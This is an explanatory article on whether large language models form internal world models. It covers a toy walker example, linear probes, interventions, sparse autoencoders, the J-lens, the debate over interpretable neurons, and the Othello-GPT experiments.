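# Abstract representations of the world in large language models, and the consequences when they are wrong

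## What it means for a language model to represent the world

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues. In the simplest case, it is trained only on text. Yet researchers have found patterns in the numbers inside these networks that match things outside the text, such as the state of a board game, the location of a city, and whether a statement is true. They disagree about how to interpret these patterns. The question matters in practice because a model that relies on an internal representation of a situation can give bad answers or take bad actions when that representation is wrong.

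### Inside a language model

Text reaches the model as tokens, short pieces that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each position the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and training compares these probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for one half and 2 bits for one quarter. Training changes the model's weights in small steps that lower the average loss.

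Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the design as a stack of layers that read from and add to a running sum. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In each layer, an attention part copies information from earlier positions in the text, and a small network then transforms the information at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector rather than overwriting it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and a final step turns it into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one position, with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

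No entry in that list is labelled with a concept such as "this text is in French". The leading hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions. Under this hypothesis, the activation is roughly the sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where w₁, w₂ and so on are fixed directions, called features, and f₁, f₂ and so on measure how strongly each concept is present. Some of the evidence is older than large language models. In vectors that represent single words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

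A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are almost at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can use this room to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Each network was trained to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features occurred often, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

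Features that share dimensions can interfere with one another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. If only one is active, with strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and setting negative values to zero recovers the right answer. If two are active at that strength, each reads as ½. If all three are equally active, they cancel, and the result is the same as if none were active. So the scheme works as long as overlapping features rarely occur together. A simple readout can also miss information that is present. In another of the paper's examples, two features share one dimension, and the best linear readout explains only half their variance, while a nonlinear one recovers both almost perfectly if they are rarely active.

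### States and abstractions: a walker on five cells

A walker starts in cell 2 of a line of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The only record is a string of moves, L for left and R for right. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) gives the rule for this kind of system. From cell q, L leads to max(q − 1, 0) and R leads to min(q + 1, 4), so a move past either end leaves the walker in place.

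The walker's cell is the state, meaning the facts about a situation that determine what can happen next. LR, RL and LLRR all lead back to cell 2, and what can happen from there is the same whichever of them the walker took. An abstraction maps many inputs to the same output because they share something that matters. Here it maps strings of moves to cells.

Now suppose the walker tosses a coin in cells 1, 2 and 3 and always turns back at the ends. After ten moves there are 324 possible strings, all ending in cell 0, 2 or 4. A model that ignores the history can only give L and R even odds, so it loses one bit per move. A model that uses only the previous move can reduce the loss to about 0.95 bits, because after an L the walker is more likely to be at the left wall, which raises the chance of R to 5 in 8. A model that tracks the cell loses one bit per move in the middle cells and nothing at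 the ends. Over a long walk, a quarter of the moves start from an end, so its average loss is 0.75 bits per move, the lowest any predictor can achieve.

The model is not told about cells, but training rewards only lower loss, and the cell is a compact summary of the history that gives the lowest loss available. The model has to keep cells 1 and 2 apart even though both give even odds for the next move, because one more L puts a walker against the wall from cell 1 but not from cell 2. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* proves that two attention layers are enough for a transformer to compute the cell for strings of any fixed length, without stepping through the moves one by one. The theorem does not show whether ordinary training finds such a solution, which has to be tested by experiment.

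### Readable, used, coherent

If someone reports that a model "represents" the walker's cell, they may mean only that the cell is readable, meaning that a probe (a small classifier trained on the activations) can recover it. They may mean that the model uses the cell, so that changing the activation from "cell 2" to "cell 4" makes the model predict L. Or they may mean that the representation is coherent enough to carry over to new tasks, such as counting the steps to the right-hand wall.

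A network may not use all the information that researchers can read from its activations. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out that one part of an activation may contain the information while later layers read only another part. With enough dimensions, some linear map will also pick out some simple fact about the world by chance. To test whether the network uses the information, a researcher needs an intervention, a deliberate edit to the activations. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the sentiment of the review. When the researchers held that neuron at one value, the network wrote favourable text, and at another value it wrote unfavourable text.

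A model can also use information that doesn't form a coherent whole. Four Rs in a row can only end in cell 4, and a network might store that rule along with several hundred others like it. Together they could predict the next move very well, and editing one would change the predictions. But nothing in the network would represent the line itself or provide a way to work out a distance. Such collections of rules are usually called "bags of heuristics." The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, thinks they may account for much of what looks like a world model, including in the well-known experiments with the board game Othello.

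Shi and colleagues grade claims about features more finely, on six levels. The lowest level requires only that some readout does better than guessing. The highest requires that an account in terms of features correctly predicts what the network would do in cases not used to build the account. Much of the argument about language models arises because people draw conclusions near the top of this scale from evidence near the bottom.

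### Whether text can be enough

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) is the best-known case against the idea that language models represent the world. It defines form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to convey with them. Those intentions concern things outside language. Bender and Koller argue that a system that learns from form alone has no access to these intentions and so cannot learn meaning.

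They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. A then sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it worked. The octopus has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with any object, so it replies with a phrase that B used in similar exchanges, "Cool idea, great job!" A accepts the reply because A reads meaning into it. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help.

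On this view, more text would not help, because people keep forming new intentions about new situations. Bender and Koller concede that a network can learn similarity between words, which they call a weak reflection of meaning, and that images or records of interaction could supply what plain text lacks. After someone pointed out that public Java code contains unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, they agreed that a learner able to interpret the tests would have partial grounding.

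In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) applied the argument to the large models of the day. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. They held that its text is not based on any intent to communicate, model of the world or model of the reader's mind, and that readers supply the coherence they find in it.

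Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the opposing view in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He didn't deny that this is statistics, but argued that compressing the statistics of what people write requires some grasp of what produced them, including the writers' thoughts and feelings. Jacob Andreas of MIT argued more modestly in a talk, *Language Models as World Models*, that once models tell long stories about complicated, counterfactual situations, it becomes hard to maintain that they only manipulate strings.

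The walker example suggests that each side is partly right. Strings of L and R are pure form, but predicting them as well as possible requires tracking the state that produced them. This counts against inferring that a system trained only on form has no model of the world. But the strings would look the same if the five cells were floors of a building and L meant "down". Text can determine the structure of a situation without determining what the situation is, and Bender and Koller's claim is about the latter. Sutskever's argument is strongest as prediction approaches perfection. The rule about the previous move already captures nearly a fifth of the possible gain, and a large enough set of such rules captures most of it, so how well a model predicts doesn't settle what is inside it.

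The octopus's failure to help with the bear turned out to be a poor forecast, since current chatbots give sensible advice on improvised weapons. But their success is weaker evidence against the argument than it seems, because many of them have also learned from images, human ratings and the results of running code, and the argument does not apply to systems trained that way.

### Competing definitions of a world model

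Researchers disagree about whether language models represent the world partly because they use words differently. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, cited a 2022 survey that asked language researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. They split almost evenly. She also found no agreed definition of "world model", and borrowed from Andreas a spectrum of things that might count as one. A look-up table holds fixed answers to fixed questions. A map of the solar system can be used to answer questions such as which planet is nearest the sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow, and a gravitational simulator can work out what would happen if the sun were heavier. Mitchell placed the geography that can be learned from word statistics at the level of the map,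 and the tracking of characters in a story closer to the orrery. She knew of little evidence for simulators inside language models. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same network has a world model because one requires only a map and the other requires a simulator.

Other fields have added their own senses. The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality on which it tries out actions. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the later history of this idea. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) trained one network to model a game environment and a second, smaller one to act using that model. Designers build the world model into such a system, so nobody has to search for it.

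Li and colleagues define what it means for a network to contain a world model that nobody built into it. There must be a simple function, usually a linear one, that maps the network's activations to a simplified description of the world that produced the input. To exclude trivial cases, they call the model "learned" only if no equally simple function gets the same description directly from the input, and "emergent" only if none gets it from the output. The model is "causal" if it determines some aspect of the network's output, and "local" if all this holds only in some situations. They think a local world model is the most one can hope for in a general-purpose system.

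These conditions are stricter than they sound. If the walker never pushes against a wall, its cell is 2 plus the number of Rs minus the number of Ls. This is a linear function of the input, so finding the cell in the activations would not be evidence of learning. The formula fails once the walker can push against the walls, so the same finding would then be evidence. The cell can't be identified from the output, because cells 1, 2 and 3 all produce even odds.

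Researchers call a representation "emergent" if a model learns it without being explicitly trained to. They also use the word for abilities that appear only above some model size.

Li and colleagues leave out how states change. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) includes it, describing the prevailing conception of a world model as internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which states change. A workable definition also requires that the language model use these representations to predict or act. In Gupta and Pruthi's view, meeting this definition still would not amount to understanding. They use Douglas Hofstadter's example of an imaginary computer made of dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When the number is 641, a certain domino never falls. A complete record of the dominoes explains this at the level of individual dominoes, by the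 neighbours that never fell either, but the explanation a person wants is that 641 is prime.

### Four ways an abstraction can be wrong

Merging means treating different states as the same. A model that merges cells 1 and 2 still gives correct odds for the next move, so the error doesn't raise its loss on that move. The error shows up after another L, when one walker must turn back and the other doesn't have to.

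Splitting means treating one state as several. LR and RL both leave the walker in cell 2, but a model might treat them as leading to different places and learn separately what follows each. If one string was rare in training, the model may predict badly after it and well after the other.

In misapplication, the representation is sound but the model activates it in the wrong situation. For example, if the walker model is given a drummer's exercise in which L and R stand for the left and right hand, it predicts an L with certainty after two opening Rs. It does so because the walker can't move past the wall to the right of cell 4, a constraint that doesn't apply to drumming.

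Misgeneralisation happens when a model learns a rule that fits the training data but gives unintended results on other inputs. Adding up the Rs and Ls is such a rule if no walker in the training data pushed against a wall. For the string LLLR, this rule puts the walker in cell 0, but the walker is actually in cell 1 because the third L had no effect. Mitchell describes a network that researchers trained to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. The malignant lesions in their collection were more likely to have a ruler beside them, and the network became more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture.

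## How a representation is read out and tested

A pattern in a language model's activations may accompany a fact without the model using that pattern. Researchers looking for representations can therefore make the same kind of mistake as the skin-lesion network that relied on rulers, and much of their work goes into checking that a pattern represents what it seems to.

### Linear probes and differences in means

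To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on many texts, saves the activation at one layer and position for each, and labels each activation with the property of interest. A linear probe multiplies every entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here a is the activation, w is the list of weights, b is the constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels, without changing the language model. If the property is a quantity, such as a date, researchers leave out σ and use w · a + b as the estimate.

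Suppose each of the walker model's activations had only two entries. Two strings that put the walker at the right-hand wall produce the activations (2, 0.5) and (3, 1.5), and two that put it somewhere else produce (0, 0.5) and (1, 1.5). A probe with w = (2, −2) and b = −1 gives (2, 0.5) a score of 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, which means a probability of 0.88 that the walker is at the wall. It gives (1, 1.5) a score of 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, or a probability of 0.12. The activation (3, 1.5) also scores 2, and (0, 0.5) also scores −2, so the probe classifies all four correctly.

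A simpler method, which needs no training, is to average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other. The averages are (2.5, 1) at the wall and (0.5, 1) elsewhere, so the difference-in-means direction is (2, 0). On average, only the first entry changes when the walker reaches the wall. The probe also put weight on the second entry because the two entries rise and fall together for some unrelated reason, and subtracting one from the other cancels that noise. So the weights of a good probe don't necessarily show where the model stores the property.

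The direction that either method finds depends on the examples. If every string that ends at the wall is also longer than the rest, the direction may track length. A difference in means contains everything that differs on average between the two groups, and the calculation can't separate what the model uses from what it doesn't.

### Why a successful probe proves little alone

A linear probe on activations with 4,096 entries can almost always fit 4,000 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore score a probe on texts that were not used to train it. But even a good score on new texts may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model has learned.

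John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label, so that "dog" might always be 17 and "ran" always 4, and trained a probe to predict the labels from the activations. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which, and this also works on test sentences that contain the same words. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its score on the real task minus its score on this control task. On ELMo, an early language model, linear probes and small neural networks both identified parts of speech with about 97 per cent accuracy. But the small networks were much better at predicting the random labels, so their accuracy was weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

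Probes can also be fitted to an untrained model for comparison. If a probe does as well on the untrained model as on the trained one, training did not make the property readable. This can happen because an untrained model's activations still carry information about the input in a scrambled form, even though its weights are random. In 2018 Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found that probes on such a model did strikingly well at grammatical tasks when they had plenty of labelled examples, but not when they had few.

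Researchers also have to decide how flexible the probe should be. Suppose an activation has one entry for the last move and one for the move before it, each +1 for R and −1 for L. No linear probe can tell whether the two moves were the same. A small neural network can learn to, in effect by multiplying the entries, but then the probe is making a comparison that the model may never have made. Linear probes are popular because they can do little computation of their own. However, they can miss what a model stores in a nonlinear form, as in Shi and colleagues' example of two features on one dimension.

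### Interventions

None of these checks shows that the model uses what the probe reads. To test that, researchers choose a direction d, often a difference in means, and state in advance how the output should change if the model relies on it. Then they run the model up to the chosen layer, edit the activation a there, and run the remaining layers on the edited version to see whether the output changes as predicted. To add the property, they replace a with a + αd, where α sets the strength. To remove it, they subtract (a · u)u, the part of a that lies along d, where u is d scaled to length 1.

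For a walker in cell 2, adding (2, 0) should raise the probability of L from one half to nearly one, as if the walker had reached the right-hand wall. The researcher then repeats the test with random edits of the same length, such as (1.2, −1.6). If these raise the probability of L as much, the model is reacting to any disturbance, and the direction has no special role.

The best-known intervention is on a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Adly Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses it to explain how to show convincingly that a feature represents something. The feature has to be sensitive, and this one became active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. It also has to be specific, because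 a feature for bridges in general would respond to the same descriptions and pictures. This one was strongly active only when the Golden Gate Bridge was present. Finally, the feature has to play a causal role. When Templeton and colleagues held it at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was itself the Golden Gate Bridge.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature is more than a passive correlate, and the experiment does show that it can drive the output. But setting a feature to ten times its maximum produces an activation unlike any that occurs in normal use, so the result is weaker evidence about what the feature does at its usual strength. Failed interventions are also hard to interpret, because the model may store a second copy of the information elsewhere, or the chosen direction may be slightly off.

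### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and differences in means find only what a researcher has thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues didn't have to guess that the model would have a feature for the bridge. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It works in two steps:

f = max(0, Wₑa + bₑ) and â = W_d f + b_d

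The first step computes the strength of each feature and sets negative values to zero. The second rebuilds the activation by multiplying each feature's direction, a column of W_d, by its strength and adding the results. Training lowers ‖a − â‖² + λΣfᵢ. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two.

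The input is a large collection of unlabelled activations. The output is a dictionary of unnamed features, so a person or another language model has to look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it stands for. Templeton and colleagues found millions of features this way, including one for transit infrastructure that responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes.

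The reconstruction is never exact. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a model predicts when the rebuilt activations replace the originals at one layer. With the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually predicted only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought many people had missed this because papers reported the loss on a scale that made the damage look small. The features the dictionary leaves out could be the ones that matter for a given question.

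The dictionary also depends on arbitrary choices. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from Meta's Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only about 30 per cent matched between runs. Thomas Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights produced features that automated scoring rated about as interpretable as features from trained transformers. A feature that looks meaningful therefore needs the same checks as a probe, including an untrained baseline and an intervention.

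### Translating activations into text

Some newer methods describe an activation in ordinary sentences. One inserts the activation into a prompt and has the same model complete a description of it. Another trains a separate model to answer questions about activations.

Anthropic has developed a third method, the natural language autoencoder. A language model called the verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The two models are trained together so that the rebuilt activation matches the original as closely as possible. At first the descriptions are uninformative and the rebuilt activations are far off, but both improve with training.

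Unlike a dictionary of features, a sentence can express how concepts relate, but it can also be fluent and wrong. A good reconstruction score shows that the text as a whole carries enough information to rebuild the activation, but not that each statement in it is true. If the verbalizer adds a false detail that the reconstructor ignores, the score stays the same. These methods also take much more compute to run than a probe.

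### The J-lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that produces words without training a second model. It builds on the logit lens, which takes an activation from the middle of a model and converts it into token scores using the step normally applied to the last layer. This works well in late layers, but earlier layers use different directions for the same concepts, so the resulting words are noise. The tuned lens is meant to correct for this by training a linear map at each layer to match the model's eventual output, but it tends to give the final answer too early and hide the steps that lead to it.

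The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from a small nudge. If someone changes the activation at layer ℓ and position t very slightly, the final-layer activations at that position and later ones shift in proportion. A table of numbers, the Jacobian matrix, records how much each entry at the final layer moves for each entry nudged at layer ℓ. In a single text, this table reflects both what a direction generally means and what the model happens to be doing with it there. To keep only the general part, Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over a thousand texts:

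J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all texts

To read an activation h from the residual stream, researchers multiply it by J_ℓ, rescale the result as the model normally would, and apply the model's final step. The output is a ranked list of the tokens that the activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later.

Suppose again that activations have two entries. On average, raising the first entry by 0.01 changes the final layer by (0.01, 0), and raising the second by 0.01 changes it by (0.005, 0.02). Then the lens turns the activation (1, 1) into (1.5, 2). If the first entry of the result is the score for "web" and the second is the score for "spider", "spider" scores higher. The logit lens would leave the activation at (1, 1), so the two words would tie.

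Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. As they moved up through the layers, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 and finally 49, which is the order in which the calculation produces them.

### Testing the J-lens with swaps

The lens also gives a direction for each token, so researchers can use it to edit activations. In a swap, they measure how much of two tokens' directions an activation contains and exchange the amounts. If an activation h contains 3 units of v_spider, the direction for "spider", and 0.5 of v_ant, the swap changes it to h − 2.5v_spider + 2.5v_ant and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

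Gurnee and colleagues tried this on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the swap from "spider" to "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed such an unspoken step, swaps produced the predicted answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model tested, and 70 per cent of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

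Swapping the intermediate concept, "spider", took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer, "8", which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer. If the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer, so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

In another test, the researchers built a representation without the lens. They averaged the activations over prompts that all implied the same intermediate concept, such as China, and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They then split this difference-in-means direction into a combination of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. Swapping only the lens part, which accounted for just 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28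 per cent, and this fell to 6 per cent when the researchers also stopped the remainder from restoring the lens part in later layers. So most of a direction that correctly identifies a concept can play little part in how the model reasons with that concept.

They found a similar pattern when they asked models to think of an item in a category and then name it. They scaled all the edits to the same size, so edit strength could not explain the difference. Swaps along the lens directions put the new item among the model's top five answers in 88 per cent of trials. Swaps using only the lens part of a difference-in-means direction did so in 59 per cent, and swaps using the remainder did so in 5 per cent. This result is less surprising than the one for reasoning, because the method selects directions by their effect on the model's later output.

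To see whether different parts of the model read the same direction, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The answers changed to match China in each case. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the predicted answer ranked first in only 76, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They tended to fail where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, so the model may represent small numbers in a way that doesn't correspond to the tokens for them.

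### What the J-lens misses

A model can also use information that the lens directions don't control. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it carried on in Spanish. It evidently also held the language in some other form, which it used for writing. Someone who tested only the continuation would have concluded that the "Spanish" direction did nothing.

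In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at every position over a range of layers. When they used the widest range, accuracy fell to near zero on questions that required an unstated intermediate step, but the model classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It did much better on mathematical word problems if it could write out its steps, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

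The researchers list several limits. The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" (hidden instructions that try to hijack a model) appears as two separate words. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them. The output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and some lists make no sense even in later layers. The lens directions never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. A concept's absence from the list is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

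### The dispute over single neurons

All these methods look for directions that combine many entries or many neurons. A neuron is one unit in the small network that each layer applies at every position. It computes a number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back to the stream. Neurons would be convenient to study because they are already part of the model, so nobody has to train a dictionary to find them.

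Researchers mostly gave up on interpreting single neurons because the neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The usual explanation was superposition.

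In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish that view, argued that it was mistaken. He works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* presents his working hypothesis, which is based partly on preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

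Cammarata thinks that many neurons look incoherent because they grow by extension during training. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. He also blames flaws in the design of early image networks. When he improved the design of one, InceptionV1, without changing its size or training data, the share of neurons in its last layer that he found easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99 and 100 per cent. He warns that the figure of 90 per cent depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single job.

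Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, studied a model that sends each token to a few of its many small networks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations for each token raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, from which another model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. This test was easy because the comparison was with random text, most of it unrelated to the neuron's subject. Predicting the neuron's activation token by token was harder. When the researchers replaced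 strong activations with values predicted from the description, they undid 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could undo.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the first of these measurements on 23 open models. For the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent between the smallest and largest models, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. So even if each neuron is easy to describe, explaining a single prediction could take hundreds of thousands of descriptions.

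The choice of texts may also matter. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that an important reason for studying the inside of models is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not hold in those situations.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

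This figure measures what a neuron contributes in a given case, so a neuron that contributed one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another would not lower it. The finding is compatible with the old observation that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, and it doesn't directly test Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main function. Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of the neurons involved represent something related to that fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

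Evidence from image models also counts against using neurons to explain a network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that in AlexNet, a network from 2012, the directions along which activations vary most gave more complete and easily understood explanations than the neurons did. But AlexNet is even older than the network whose design Cammarata blames for its messy neurons, so this result has little bearing on current language models.

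Even if nearly every neuron turned out to be readable, superposition in the residual stream would remain. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, each of which adds its own vector to a residual stream with only 4,096 entries. Anyone who probes or edits the stream therefore has to deal with overlapping features.

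## Board games and small programs: models that track a state they were never shown

It is hard to check whether a probe has found the state of the world behind ordinary text, because nobody can write that state down in full. In a board game, researchers know the exact state after every move. They can train a small model on lists of moves, without showing it a board, and then look for the board in its activations. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess for this purpose and showed that, with a suitable notation, simple prompts can test what a model has kept track of. The first experiments to look for the board inside such a model used Othello, which has simpler rules.

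### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, starting with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so the colour of a square depends on later moves as well as the one that filled it.

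Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello, using 20 million games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 squares that players can fill had its own token, and nothing in the tokens indicated that C4 is next to B4. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained model.

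To test whether the model was recalling games, the researchers removed the quarter of all possible games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. A model trained on the rest still made errors only 0.02 per cent of the time, so it can't have relied on memorised move lists. However, some of the missing boards can also arise from other openings, so not all of the positions were new.

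The researchers then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20 per cent, not much better than the 27 per cent on an untrained model. Probes that were small neural networks did far better, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent after the seventh layer, against about 25 per cent on the untrained model.

To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output changed to the other colour. Later layers partly undid the change, so the researchers repeated the edit at five successive layers. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board allowed eight moves, for example, they took the model's top eight and counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones left out. The edit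 reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12.

The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce, where the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model must therefore be able to combine the states of individual squares in new ways. On an ordinary board, an edit might instead work by making the activations resemble those from another game the model could have seen, but no such game exists for an unreachable board.

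### "Mine" and "yours"

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell recalls that she was not impressed at first, because a neural network used as a probe might compute the board state itself. The edits are some evidence against this, but she changed her mind only when a second group found the board state with linear probes.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model but labelled each disc as belonging to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. A linear probe then classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly after the seventh layer, whereas with the black and white labels it never got above 75 per cent.

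The difference arises because the colour of "my" discs depends on whose turn it is. For a square with a disc on it, let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 if Black is the current player and −1 if White is. The disc's colour is then m × t, where +1 means black. A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them, and since the players alternate, m alone is almost no help in predicting colour. The probe can still recognise empty squares, which make up about half the board over a whole game. If it guesses the colour of the rest, it should be right about 75 per cent of the time overall, which matches the observed accuracy.

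So the first linear probes failed because researchers had described the board in the wrong terms. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. They imagine a physics model in which a neuron represents the squared distance between two objects. This could be called a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of the quantity in Newton's law of gravity. The researchers studying Othello knew everything about the state and still chose an unsuitable description at first. The state is far less clear in ordinary language, so a probe's failure to find something in a language model is weak evidence that it isn't there.

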